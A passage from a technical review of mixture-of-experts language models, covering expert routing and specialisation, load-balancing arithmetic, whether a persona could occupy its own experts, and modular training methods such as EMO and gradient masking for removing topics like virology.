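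Fine-tuning largely produces the default assistant, and it happens after routing has mostly formed. Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned OLMoE to follow instructions and then to match human preferences. The overall distribution of tokens over experts stayed about the same through both stages, even though they had switched off the balancing pressure that could have held it in place. Xue and colleagues found indirect evidence of the same stability. Their model skipped tokens when an expert was full, and it skipped many more in chat data than in ordinary training text. Fine-tuning on chat conversations did not significantly change this. Turning a text predictor into an assistant therefore seems not to require a large shift in which experts run. It may instead change what the experts or the shared parts of the model compute.

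### Subjects and vocabularies in OLMoE

OLMoE, released in September 2024, brought subject experts back into the discussion. Muennighoff and colleagues defined an expert's domain specialisation as the share of a domain's tokens for which the router selects that expert:

$$\text{domain specialisation}(E_i, D) = \frac{N_{E_i,D}}{N_D}$$

where $N_D$ is the number of tokens from domain $D$ and $N_{E_i,D}$ is the number of those that go to expert $E_i$. Equal use would give 12.5%. For text from arXiv, one expert in the first layer scored nearly 100%. Many other experts were far above or below 12.5% for distinctive sources such as arXiv and GitHub, a site for computer code. On a broad sample of web pages the experts were much more evenly used. When the same team applied the measure to Mixtral, every domain was close to Mixtral's own equal-use level of 25%, in agreement with Jiang and colleagues.

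Their other measure, vocabulary specialisation, is the share of a given token's occurrences that go to one expert. For this they counted only the highest-weighted expert, so chance was 1 in 64, or 1.6%. In one middle layer, expert 43 was the top choice for every occurrence of "Armenian" in the sample, 95% of those of "Iraq" and 86% of those of "Egypt". Expert 3 took 91% of "brother", 78% of "daughter" and 72% of "father". Expert 7 specialised in religious words, and expert 0 in a mixture that looks like spam, including "pills", "login" and "password". (The sample was small, and the team included any token with at least ten occurrences, so some of the percentages of 100 may rest on very few cases.)

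These vocabularies account for at least some of the domain patterns. Expert 3 was one of the three busiest experts in its layer on text from books, and Muennighoff and colleagues connect this with its family words, which are much more common in books than in scientific papers or code. They note that domains generally differ in their distributions of words, so specialisation by domain is closely linked to specialisation by vocabulary. OLMoE agrees with OpenMoE on this point, although OLMoE reported clear domain specialisation and OpenMoE reported almost none.

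In OLMoE's later layers, however, routing followed the token the model was about to predict more closely than the token it had just read. The next token depends on context, often heavily. After "I will", an assistant is likely to continue with "help" and a murderer in a story with something else, so the model might route the word "will" to different experts for the two characters.

### Why Mixtral's experts differed less

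Xue and colleagues also applied their token test to two other models. Routing in DeepSeekMoE, which was trained from scratch, clearly depended on token identity, as it did in OpenMoE. Mixtral did not show the same clear dependence. The table compares Mixtral with the two models whose developers published the most detailed routing analyses. Its fourth column gives the average share of tokens for which an expert is the top choice.

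| Model | Experts per layer | Experts run per token | Average top-choice share | Start of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMoE (8B) | 32 | 2 | 3.1% | From scratch |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 8 | 2 | 12.5% | Probably from a dense model |
| OLMoE | 64 | 8 | 1.6% | From scratch |

The number of experts could produce the difference by itself. Family words are a small fraction of any text. They can form a noticeable part of the work of an OLMoE expert that is the top choice for 1.6% of tokens, but other words would far outnumber them in a Mixtral expert that is the top choice for 12.5%. Mixtral's experts are also about 28 times the size of OLMoE's within a layer, so each has room to process many unrelated kinds of word well. Sending a word to the right expert helps less if several experts can process it well.

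The start of training could matter as well. Both Xue and colleagues and Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that Mistral AI made Mixtral by upcycling, a method that copies the feed-forward network of a finished dense model into every expert and then continues training with a new router. Right after the copying, the experts are identical. If both chosen experts compute the same function $E$, and their weights add up to one as Mixtral's do, then

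$$g_1 E(h) + g_2 E(h) = E(h)$$

whichever two experts the router picks. At that moment, no routing choice gives better predictions than any other, so the prediction error cannot teach the router anything. The experts have to drift apart first. In a model trained from scratch, they differ from the beginning because their parameters start at different random values, and a small early advantage on some words can grow.

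Muennighoff and colleagues think starting all experts from the same solution limits how far they can specialise later. Xue and colleagues add that the dense model has already learned much about meaning before it has a router, so the router is less likely to learn a crude rule based on token identity.

Neither explanation has been properly tested. Both groups cite the researcher Tianle Cai for the claim that Mixtral came from the dense model Mistral 7B, so they don't provide independent support for it. Jiang and colleagues state that the two models share an architecture, but not that one started from the other's parameters. Muennighoff and colleagues turned a dense model into one with eight experts, a process called upcycling, and compared it with an equivalent model trained from scratch, which caught up after about 500 billion tokens. They compared the models' performance but not how specialised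 their experts became. Researchers could separate the two explanations by training a model with eight large experts from scratch, or upcycling a dense model into one with 64 small experts, and then repeating the routing analysis.

If small, numerous experts and training from scratch favour specialisation, a model like OLMoE is a more promising place to look for a persona's own experts than one like Mixtral. But OLMoE's experts specialised mostly in particular vocabularies.

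### Two characters who say the same words

How much a persona's vocabulary alone can change an expert's workload is simple to calculate. The share of speaker $s$'s words that go to expert $i$ is

$$P(i \mid s) = \sum_w P(w \mid s)\; P(i \mid w, s)$$

where $w$ runs over the vocabulary. The first factor is how often the speaker uses the word, and the second is how often the word goes to the expert when that speaker says it. Xue and colleagues' results imply that the second factor depends mostly on $w$ and hardly at all on the rest of the text. If so, two characters who both say "the" will usually share an expert for it, and only the first factor can differ between them.

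The first factor alone can make an expert look as if it belongs to a villain. Suppose threatening words make up 5% of a villain's lines and 1% of an assistant's. Suppose also that some expert processes 80% of threatening words and 2% of all others, no matter who is speaking. It will then process 5.9% of the villain's words and 2.8% of the assistant's. Routing counts would show the expert running about twice as often for the villain, even though it would treat the same threat the same way if the assistant quoted it. The pattern in OpenMoE's Expert 21 was easy to explain because an equals sign is easy to recognise as a feature of code. A persona's vocabulary is more diffuse, so a similar mistake would be harder to spot.

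To find out whether the speaker affects routing beyond vocabulary, an experimenter has to have two characters say the same sentence and compare the experts chosen for each token. None of these routing analyses did this. The comparison of translated TED talks kept the content and changed the words. Xue and colleagues also plotted routing on MT-Bench, a set of test conversations that includes role-play, but they singled out only the routing for mathematics, which they attributed to its special tokens. Distinctive routing for role-play would have been ambiguous anyway, because the role-play conversations use different words from the others.

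The evidence against persona experts in 2024 was indirect, because researchers had studied routing by subject, language and task rather than by persona. They found that tokens explained much of the routing, but they mostly examined averages over whole collections of text or a few hand-picked tokens. Either method could miss a modest effect of the speaker on how words like "will" or "open" were routed. Researchers began to measure the influence of context in finer detail in 2026.

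## How load balancing limits experts reserved for one persona

In the speech networks of 1990, an expert could sit idle or handle only one child's speech. Developers of language models usually prevent this with load balancing, which keeps the experts in a layer about equally busy during training. An expert can then serve one persona alone only if that persona speaks often enough to keep it as busy as the others, and most personas probably don't.

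### How training balances the load

Without load balancing, experts with a small early lead pull further ahead, as in the 1991 mixtures, until the router relies on a few experts and the others get little training. Uneven use also wastes hardware, because large models spread their experts over many processors and a layer can't finish before its busiest expert does. *Demons in the Detail* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives both reasons for load balancing.

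Shazeer and colleagues penalised variation in the experts' loads in their 2017 models. Later developers mostly use a simpler penalty, the auxiliary loss:

$$L_{\text{balance}} = n \sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i\, P_i$$

Here $n$ is the number of routed experts in the layer, $f_i$ is expert $i$'s share of all expert selections in a batch of text, and $P_i$ is the average probability that the router's softmax gave expert $i$ over the same tokens. Some developers scale $f_i$ differently, which changes only the units. Developers multiply this penalty by a small weight, such as the 0.01 that Muennighoff and colleagues used for OLMoE, and add it to the prediction error that training minimises.

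In a layer of four experts, the penalty is $4 \times 4 \times 0.25^2 = 1$ if each expert has an $f$ and a $P$ of 0.25. If one expert has an $f$ and a $P$ of 0.7 and the others have 0.1 for each, the penalty is $4 \times (0.49 + 0.03) = 2.08$. Because $f_i$ is a count, training can't adjust it directly. Instead, training adjusts $P_i$, lowering the router's probabilities most for the experts with the largest $f_i$.

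Muennighoff and colleagues trained one model with the load-balancing penalty and one without, and the model with the penalty predicted text better after only a few billion tokens. They still called removing the penalty an important direction for research, because forcing a model to use its experts roughly equally limits its flexibility.

The penalty can also push against good predictions, since it discourages the router from choosing the best expert for a token when that expert is already busy. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, replaced it with an adjustable bias $b_i$ for each expert. The router picks the $k$ experts with the highest $s_{i,t} + b_i$, where $s_{i,t}$ is its ordinary score for token $t$. After each training step the bias changes by a fixed amount $u$:

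$$b_i \leftarrow b_i + u \cdot \text{sign}(\bar{c} - c_i)$$

where $c_i$ is the number of tokens the expert received in the last batch and $\bar{c}$ is the average over experts. An underused expert's bias rises and an overused expert's falls. The bias affects only which experts run, and the weights on their outputs still come from $s_{i,t}$.

In a 1-billion-parameter model, the busiest expert in a layer received on average 72% more than an equal share of the load with the auxiliary loss and 4% more with the bias method, which also gave slightly better predictions. DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind this work, then used the bias method in a far larger model. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes 256 routed experts per layer, of which 8 run for each token, plus one shared expert.

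### Balancing over a few documents or over many

The formula doesn't specify how much text to count over, and for a persona that amount matters more than the choice between a penalty and a bias. Training runs on many processors at once, each handling a few sequences of text called a micro-batch. Qiu and colleagues found that most open training software computed the penalty within each micro-batch and then averaged the results. Developers often fill a micro-batch with text from a single domain.

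Suppose a layer has two experts, and the router sends all of a micro-batch of code to expert 1 and all of a micro-batch of novels to expert 2. If the penalty is calculated within each micro-batch, it is $2 \times (1 \times 1) = 2$, the worst possible value. If it is calculated over both together, each expert has half the work and the penalty is 1, the value for an even split. The router is therefore penalised for this division of labour only when the penalty is calculated within each micro-batch.

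An expert reserved for a villain would be idle in every document that has no villain. If load balancing required experts to be used exactly equally within each document, such an expert couldn't exist, however common villains were overall.

Qiu and colleagues added a communication step that shares the counts $f_i$ across processors, so that the penalty applies to the whole batch. They trained models of 3.4, 15 and 43 billion parameters. With micro-batch balancing, no expert's selection frequency exceeded 0.15 on code, mathematics or English literature, and on literature most experts were about equally busy. With the wider batch, many experts exceeded 0.2 on mathematics. (Equal use would be about 0.06 in the smallest model and 0.025 in the others.)

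The 15-billion-parameter model's score on a test of school mathematics problems also rose, from 48.1% to 54.3%. To check whether the gain came simply from counting more tokens, the team also counted over a random sample from the whole batch that was no larger than a micro-batch. The small model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 8.17 with ordinary micro-batches and 8.04 with both the random samples and the full batch. So nearly all the benefit came from the variety of the text.

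DeepSeek's results are consistent with this. In its 1-billion-parameter models, the prediction loss was 2.258 with a per-sequence penalty and 2.253 with either a whole-batch penalty or the bias method. DeepSeek also found clearer specialisation by domain in a larger model that used the bias method than in one that used the auxiliary loss.

Qiu and colleagues suggest that micro-batch balancing partly explains why earlier researchers found experts for tokens but not for subjects. That is plausible for Mixtral and OpenMoE, but it can't be the whole explanation. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), who chose large-batch balancing for their own model, report in *EMO* that OLMoE had strong domain patterns even though it used micro-batch balancing too. The new subject experts could also be vocabulary experts. Three kinds of Chinese text shared many of their busiest experts, and these hardly overlapped with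 the busiest experts for code, as one would expect if routing followed words. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis relies mainly on selection frequencies. An assistant and a villain who both speak English differ much less than Chinese and code do, so balancing over larger batches may not produce persona experts even though it permits them.

### Why DeepSeekMoE added shared experts

If a router has to spread tokens evenly, many experts probably learn the same grammar and common facts. Dai and colleagues included shared experts in DeepSeekMoE to prevent this duplication.

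The DeepSeekMoE paper tested whether the routed experts could do without the shared one in a model with 2 billion parameters, which ran 1 shared expert and 7 of 63 routed experts for each token. Switching off the shared expert and running an eighth routed expert in its place raised the prediction loss from 1.81 to 2.41, which was worse than the 2.06 of a small dense model with a tenth of the parameters. The model had never trained without its shared expert, so some damage was inevitable, but the routed experts clearly didn't hold a full copy of what the shared expert had learned.

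In another test, Dai and colleagues barred each token from its highest-ranked routed experts, forcing the router to use lower-ranked ones. This hurt DeepSeekMoE more than a comparison model that had no shared experts and the same loss before the test, which suggests that DeepSeekMoE's routed experts were harder to replace.

If routed experts duplicate each other less, a skill is more likely to be stored in only a few of them, which is one of the conditions for reserving it for one persona. But a villain persona's tokens would also run through the shared expert and depend heavily on it, as every other persona's would.

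### How much a persona must speak to fill an expert

Equal use puts a limit on exclusive experts. The derivation below is simple arithmetic and not a result from any of these papers.

Suppose a layer has $n$ routed experts, each token selects $k$ of them, and the persona produces a fraction $q$ of the $T$ tokens over which training balances the load. All the tokens together make $kT$ selections, so each expert receives $kT/n$. The persona's own tokens make $qkT$ selections. If all of these went to experts that nobody else used, the number of such experts, $m$, would be at most

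$$m \;\le\; \frac{q\,k\,T}{k\,T/n} \;=\; q\,n$$

With $n = 128$ experts per layer and a persona that produces $q = 1\%$ of the tokens, $qn$ is 1.28, or about one expert per layer. If $k = 8$, each token needs eight. The persona can run entirely on its own routed experts only if $qn$ is at least $k$, which means producing at least $k/n = 6.25\%$ of the tokens.

If the load is balanced exactly, the persona cannot have even one exclusive expert. A token can select the same expert only once, so each expert must process 6.25% of all tokens, and the persona accounts for only 1%. A persona needs at least 6.25% of all tokens to have any exclusive expert, and at exactly 6.25% it can have eight if all its tokens use the same eight.

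The threshold is lower in models that run a smaller fraction of their experts.

| Model | Experts per layer | Experts run per token | Smallest share of tokens for an exclusive expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| OLMoE | 64 | 8 | 12.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 8 | 6.25% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 128 | 4 | 3.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 256 | 8 | 3.1% |

(The dimensions of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model from Alibaba, come from *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026). The thresholds assume exactly equal use over the whole batch, which not all of these developers aimed for.)

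One villain from one novel would fall far below any of these thresholds. A category as broad as fictional dialogue might reach 3% of a training set, depending on how many novels and scripts it contains. Any specialized experts would therefore be more likely to serve a broad group than an individual, as in the speech experiments.

### How many experts one reply uses

A second calculation, also not from the papers, shows how quickly a reply spreads over a layer when routing is even. Suppose each token selects 8 of 128 experts at random and independently of the other tokens. A given expert misses one token with probability $1 - 8/128 = 0.9375$, and misses all 100 tokens of a short reply with probability $0.9375^{100}$, or about 0.0016. The expected number of unused experts in the layer is

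$$128 \times 0.9375^{100} \approx 0.2$$

In a model like Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 48 layers and 6,144 routed experts, a single paragraph would leave only about ten experts unused. If routing worked this way, a villain and an assistant would use almost the same experts after a few sentences each.

Real routing is more concentrated, and any concentration increases the number of unused experts. Suppose that, for a particular kind of text, 32 of the experts each have a 22% chance of processing a token and the other 96 each have a 1% chance. The average is still eight experts per token, but about 35 experts go unused in a 100-token reply. Repeating choices across tokens has a similar effect. If the router kept each random choice for four tokens, the reply would include only 25 independent choices and leave about 25 experts unused.

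Some evidence also suggests concentration inside the experts. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) selected the neurons associated with a domain of text and found most of them in a minority of experts, while many experts had few or none. So a reply may use nearly every expert even though only some of them matter for its subject. An expert that processes one token in a hundred counts as used in this calculation, but it may contribute almost nothing to the persona's abilities.

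### How firm the limit is

Neither form of balancing guarantees exactly equal use, and the auxiliary loss readily allows some kinds of inequality. In the example with 128 experts, a persona with 1% of the tokens could have eight exclusive experts if each ran at 16% of an equal load. The other 120 experts would be only 5.6% busier than average. Wang, Gao and colleagues measured a much larger imbalance of 72% under the auxiliary loss, but their figure describes the busiest expert and doesn't show whether any were nearly idle.

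The penalty for this arrangement would also be small. If the router's average probabilities matched the experts' loads, $L_{\text{balance}}$ would rise from 1 to about 1.05, which at a weight of 0.01 adds 0.0005 to the total loss for each layer. Because the persona produces only one token in a hundred, its separate experts would have to reduce its prediction loss by about 0.05 per token for each layer to offset this. That seems achievable for a single layer, but if the developer adds up the penalties across dozens of layers, the required reduction could exceed the persona's entire prediction loss.

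The bias method makes it much harder for an expert to stay idle. An expert at 16% of an equal load counts as underused after every step, so its bias keeps rising until it attracts other tokens. DeepSeek-V3's routing scores lie between 0 and 1, and its bias moves by 0.001 per step. After 1,000 steps of underuse, an expert's bias would have risen by 1, so it would outrank any expert whose own bias had not risen, even for tokens it handled badly. Training ran for over 200,000 steps at the published batch sizes.

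Developers sometimes relax balancing late in training. OLMoE's developers did so during fine-tuning, with little effect on its routing. DeepSeek stopped updating the biases for the last 500 billion of DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion training tokens, but left them at their existing values. Qiu and colleagues switched from micro-batch to large-batch balancing partway through a run. Even switching after a tenth of training gave only about half the improvement of using large batches throughout. Relaxing balancing late therefore seems unlikely to create persona experts by itself, although the arithmetic of balancing would no longer prevent them from forming.

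Load balancing limits a persona's exclusive use of experts, but the persona can still favour a fixed and recognisable set that it shares with other speakers. If each token is routed to eight of 128 equally busy experts, a villain who produces 1% of the tokens could use the same eight experts for every word. Each of those experts would process 6.25% of all tokens, so the villain would account for 16% of its work and other speakers for the remaining 84%.

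Researchers have found preferences of this kind for languages. *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) measured how much more or less often each expert ran on text in a given language or task than on a baseline. Most experts ran about as often or slightly less often, while a small percentage ran much more often.

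## Models built so that groups of experts can stand alone, 2021 to 2026

In the language models described so far, training decided what each expert did, and the experts mostly split up the vocabulary. Other researchers chose in advance what a part of the network should learn, or at least which texts should use the same part. They could then test whether that part works alone, or which abilities the model loses when that part is removed. Showing that a persona has its own machinery would require the same tests, but these researchers mostly tested parts assigned to subjects or sources of text.

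### One expert for each source of text

In *DEMix Layers*, Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021) assigned experts by hand, as Hampshire and Waibel had done for speakers. They trained language models on text from eight sources, including court opinions, medical papers, Reddit comments and Amazon reviews, and gave each source its own expert in every layer. During training, each document's source label determines which expert processes all its tokens, so there is no learned router. All sources share the same attention and embeddings.

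With 125 million parameters in use at a time, the model with separate experts had a perplexity of 18.4, against 19.9 for a dense model trained on the same balance of text. With 1.3 billion, the advantage was gone, and the separate experts scored 13.8 against the dense model's 13.6. Gururangan and colleagues also tried starting each of the dense model's texts with a token that named the source. At the largest size, this lowered the dense model's perplexity to 13.4. The separate experts matched that only when the team combined the predictions of several of them. A large enough network seems to benefit from knowing the source without needing separate parameters for it. Nakamura and Sawai found something similar for voices.

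The DEMix team proposed deleting an expert to cut the model off from an unwanted source without further training. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) later tested how well this works when some labels are missing. A small model was trained on children's stories, with one expert for stories that mention trees, forests or woodlands and another for everything else. Deleting the tree expert made the model worse at tree stories, as intended, when all of them were labelled, but better at them when some were not. In the second case, the tree expert had learned only from the labelled tree stories, while the other expert had a much larger training set that included the unlabelled ones.

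### Separate models joined afterwards

In DEMix, attention learns from every source, so deleting an expert can't remove everything the model learned from its documents. Li, Gururangan and colleagues (2022), in *Branch-Train-Merge*, went further and separated whole models. They first train one seed model on mixed text, then copy it and train each copy on a different domain, with no further contact between the copies. To predict the next token $x_t$, they blend the copies' predictions:

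$$p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_j p(D=j \mid x_{<t})\; p_j(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_{<t}$ is the text so far, $p_j$ is the prediction of copy $j$, and $p(D=j \mid x_{<t})$ is the estimated probability that the text belongs to domain $j$. This estimate depends on how well each copy predicted the text so far. If two domains are equally likely at the start and one copy gave the text ten times the probability the other gave it, their estimated probabilities become 0.91 and 0.09.

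With the same training computation, the largest set of eight models reached an average perplexity of 14.6, against 15.6 for DEMix and 16.3 for a dense model. The eight models also had the most parameters, 10.4 billion in total against 7 billion for DEMix. Models trained on random portions of the text did not do well, so the gain came from specialisation and not simply from blending several models.

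Li and colleagues argue that because the copies share no parameters, deleting one guarantees that its data will never influence a prediction again. They acknowledge that this guarantee fails if the seed model's training text included the same domain, because the other copies would still retain some of what the seed model learned from it. Half of the training computation in their main comparison went into the seed model, so the copies could retain a lot.

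Both designs need documents with labels. Gururangan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Expert Language Models with Unsupervised Domain Discovery*, replaced the labels with automatic clusters. They sorted documents into clusters of equal size by word use, giving rare words more weight, and trained a separate model on each cluster, with up to 128 models in total. Running only the model whose cluster was closest to the text still beat a dense model. The choice of models could also stay fixed for the second half of a document without hurting performance, so these domains are stable over long stretches of text, as a persona would have to be. But the team notes that clustering by word use assumes that domains differ in vocabulary. A hero and a villain in one novel would also share a cluster, because the method sorts whole documents. *Breaking the Curse of Multilinguality with Cross-lingual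 Expert Language Models* (2024) applies the same kind of design to languages instead of English-language domains.

*Branch-Train-MiX* (2024) combines the separately trained copies into one mixture-of-experts model. It uses the copies' feed-forward networks as the experts, averages their other weights, including attention, and then trains the whole model further. Averaging puts some of what each copy learned into layers that every token uses, and the further training can spread it more widely. Deleting an expert therefore can't give the guarantee that Li and colleagues offered for separate models.

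Wang and colleagues, who built the model EMO, place FlexOlmo (2025), subtitled "Open language models for flexible data use", in the same family. Its developers also trained the experts separately on predefined portions of the data and then merged them. In both designs, a subset of the experts can run without the others. The EMO team objects that the developer has to divide all the training text into domains beforehand. The domain labels can be ambiguous or hard to get, and the team thinks fixed domains limit the model's overall performance.

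### Letting each document choose a pool of experts

EMO, released in May 2026, uses no domain labels. It keeps a learned router, but during training the router must select experts for all tokens in a document from the same pool. The idea is that tokens in one document usually concern the same subject, so documents on similar subjects should come to use similar pools.

The router first computes its usual probabilities $p_t$ for each of the document's $T$ tokens. The pool $\mathcal{D}$ consists of the $d$ experts with the highest average probability over the whole document:

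$$\mathcal{D} = \text{top-}d\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t\right)$$

The model then sets the probability of every expert outside the pool to zero and rescales the others so that they add up to one:

$$\hat{p}_t(i) = \frac{p_t(i)}{\sum_{j \in \mathcal{D}} p_t(j)} \quad \text{for } i \in \mathcal{D}$$

Each token then goes to the $k$ experts with the highest $\hat{p}_t$. Suppose a layer has four experts and a document has two tokens, with probabilities (0.6, 0.25, 0.1, 0.05) and (0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.4). The averages are 0.35, 0.275, 0.15 and 0.225, so a pool of two contains experts 1 and 2. The second token's highest probability is for expert 4, which is outside the pool. Within the pool, its probabilities for experts 1 and 2 become 0.25 and 0.75, so if each token uses one expert, it goes to expert 2.

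Balancing the load within each micro-batch made training unstable, so the team balanced it over large batches. They also had to vary the size of the pool. In a shorter experiment, a model trained with 32 experts in every pool scored 36.6% on MMLU, a four-option test covering 57 subjects, when it ran with 32 experts, but 33.6% when it ran with all 128. When each document got a pool of random size during training, the scores were 37.0% and 38.1%. The final model therefore draws the pool size $d$ at random, from 8 to all 127 routed experts. The average pool contains about 67 experts, so the restriction on a typical document is fairly loose.

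EMO has 14 billion parameters, uses 1 billion of them per token, and was trained on 1 trillion tokens. Each layer has 127 routed experts and one shared expert. For comparison, Wang and colleagues trained a standard model with the same architecture on the same text. They describe the two as equal in overall performance, but EMO scored 0.8 to 1.9 points lower on four of the five groups of tests and 0.4 points higher on MMLU. It also scored lower on the same four in shorter runs of 130 billion tokens, so the gap is probably real, though small.

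The main experiment tested whether part of the model can perform as well as the whole in one subject. For physics, for example, the team ran some practice questions through the model, ranked the experts in each layer by their average routing probability, and deleted all but the highest-ranked ones. They then tested the reduced model on other physics questions. Keeping a quarter of the experts lowered EMO's score by about 1 point, and keeping an eighth lowered it by about 3. The standard model lost about 10 and 15 points. Its full score on MMLU was 42.4%, and guessing gives 25%, so a 15-point loss leaves it barely better than guessing. A more elaborate way of selecting the experts did not prevent this.

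The team also took the standard model, already trained on a trillion tokens, and imposed expert pools only in a final phase of 50 billion tokens, less than 5% of its training. The table gives MMLU scores without any later fine-tuning.

| Experts kept per layer | EMO, with pools throughout training | Standard model, with pools only in the final phase |
|---|---|---|
| 128 (all) | 42.8% | 42.3% |
| 64 | 42.5% | 41.3% |
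| 32 | 41.4% | 38.8% |
| 16 | 39.9% | 35.4% |
| 8 | 36.1% | 32.1% |

The late change worked less well, but with a quarter of its experts, the adapted model still lost only 3.5 points instead of about 10. This suggests that developers can at least partly reorganise a trained model's experts if they train for it directly, even though routing in OLMoE took shape early and hardly changed during fine-tuning.

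### What the pools correspond to

To find out what EMO's groups of experts had in common, Wang and colleagues took the first 100 tokens of each of 12,000 documents and sorted them into 32 clusters by their routing probabilities. The standard model's clusters were mostly kinds of word, such as prepositions, proper names and definite articles, and the tokens of one document were spread across many clusters. EMO's clusters were subjects and kinds of document, such as health, news reporting, US politics, and reviews of films and music. Most tokens of a document fell in the same cluster, but the first tokens of all the documents had a separate cluster because the router had no context yet to indicate the subject. In most cases, that single token was enough to establish a routing pattern that often lasted for the rest of the text.

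The team also compared average expert use across 24 human-labelled subject areas, using cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two areas use the experts in the same proportions. Most pairs of areas scored above 0.6 in the standard model and below 0.4 in EMO, especially in later layers. This suggests that EMO's experts follow something broader than vocabulary, but different subjects also use different words, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of subject from that of vocabulary.

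These results establish only half of what ownership of a capability requires. Keeping the physics experts and deleting the others shows that physics doesn't need the others. It doesn't show that history could do without the physics experts, or that the model would forget physics if a developer deleted them. Wang and colleagues suggest switching off the clusters for gambling, adult content or biomedical knowledge, but as a future use. They do have one indirect sign that skills are localised. For a miscellaneous category of questions that belong to no particular subject, reduced versions of EMO did worse than small models trained from scratch. (The averages for reduced models leave this category out.)

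### Choosing which parameters learn from a text

Cloud and colleagues approached separation from the other side, by controlling where the model stores what it learns. In ordinary training, every example produces a gradient, which gives the direction in which to adjust each parameter to reduce the prediction error. Gradient routing blocks some of these adjustments, depending on the example. In its simplest form, parameter $\theta_j$ changes after example $z$ according to

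$$\theta_j \leftarrow \theta_j - \eta\; m_j(z)\, \frac{\partial L(z)}{\partial \theta_j}$$

where $L(z)$ is the prediction error, $\eta$ is the size of the step, and the mask $m_j(z)$ is 1 if the parameter may learn from this example and 0 if it may not. (Cloud and colleagues apply their masks to the network's intermediate values, which has a similar but less direct effect.) The whole network still makes the prediction. If a virology text may only change a small set of neurons, those neurons can rely on grammar and general knowledge stored elsewhere, and they have to learn only what is peculiar to virology.

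The team added spare neurons to a model of 28 million parameters, routed the learning from stories about trees to those neurons, and deleted the neurons after training. A few more training steps on the other stories repaired some of the damage. When every tree story had a label, leaving these stories out of the training text was the most robust method. When some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more of the model's skill with tree stories than leaving out the labelled ones did. However, it also worsened performance on the other stories, and this effect grew with the amount of text routed.

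The method relies on labels but also works on text without them, an effect Cloud and colleagues call absorption. They suggest that training on labelled tree stories builds features useful for trees in the chosen neurons, and that these neurons are also active on unlabelled tree stories and already help to predict them. This leaves less error to drive the rest of the network to learn the same thing. In another experiment, the team routed only the token "California" to a single dimension of a model's hidden state. After training, that dimension was also among the closest matches for "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which the team had never routed.

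They then tried to remove virology from a 700-million-parameter model by routing 20 tokens, such as "virus", "genome" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting these neurons at first harmed general ability at least as much as virology, raising the loss by 1.69 on biology texts relevant to weapons and by 1.94 on ordinary educational web pages. The team then trained the model for 32 steps on ordinary text and for 20 more on two examples of the biology texts. This brought the loss on ordinary text to within 0.03 of its original level, while the loss on the biology texts remained 0.18 above. The results were nearly the same when the 20 routed tokens were excluded from the loss, so the model had lost more than the ability to predict those words.

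### How well the separation holds

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking, which applies the formula above directly to the parameters. Text that clearly concerns the unwanted topic can change only the chosen parameters. For some of the text that clearly doesn't concern the topic, the model predicts with the chosen parameters set to zero, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. The remaining text, which may contain unlabelled examples of the topic, trains the whole model as usual.

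In a test on stories in English and Spanish, the team reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 neurons in each layer for Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved parameters, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish. This leakage shrank as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. When the team switched the masks off, the gradients from Spanish text still fell mainly on the Spanish parameters, as the absorption account predicts.

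Shilov and colleagues then trained a model of 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. They compared it with two models trained on filtered text, one without the biology articles and one also without medicine, chemistry and environmental science. At the same level of general knowledge, their model was worse at biology than both. It kept some knowledge of the neighbouring fields, where it did better than the model with the stricter filter but worse than the other. Reaching a given level of general knowledge took 5 to 6% more computation.

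A deletion is of little use if brief fine-tuning undoes it, so the team retrained each model on biology until it performed as well as a model with nothing deleted.

| How the developers removed biology | Biology text needed to relearn it |
|---|---|
| Corrupting the finished model's internal representation of the topic | 13 million tokens |
| Leaving biology articles out of training | 85 million tokens |
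| Leaving out biology and neighbouring subjects | 92 million tokens |
| Selective gradient masking, then deletion | 92 million tokens |

Biology made up 3.7% of the 3.7 billion training tokens, or about 137 million. Relearning it after the deletion took about two-thirds as much biology text as the original training set contained, which is good evidence that the deleted parameters had held the knowledge. Shilov and colleagues expect that users could still supply the missing information in the prompt, as they can with models that were never trained on it.

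Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, scaled the idea up to models with 5 billion parameters. Each layer has a large core network that is always active and a small module for each of four topics: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. A text on virology always trains the virology module and sometimes the core as well. Because the modules share the core, they don't each have to learn basic language again. The team considers this repeated learning the main weakness of DEMix when one domain has far less text than the others.

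The team measured skill as the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same loss. A model trained on children's stories scored 0.99 on a kind of story whose module was active and 0.61 on one whose module was off. It could still predict the second kind fairly well because most of what a story requires is ordinary English. On the four technical topics, with half of the text unlabelled, the model averaged 0.60 on topics whose modules were off, compared with 0.85 when the team instead left the labelled texts out of training. Several modules could be active together without interfering with each other. Switching off a module removed more of the model's skill in that topic as the models grew, probably because more of a large model's skill in a subject comes from knowledge specific to it.

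Roland and colleagues warn that some skills may overlap too much for any method to separate them cleanly. They also don't know whether fine-tuning a model into an assistant would strengthen the separation or weaken it.

### From topics to behaviour

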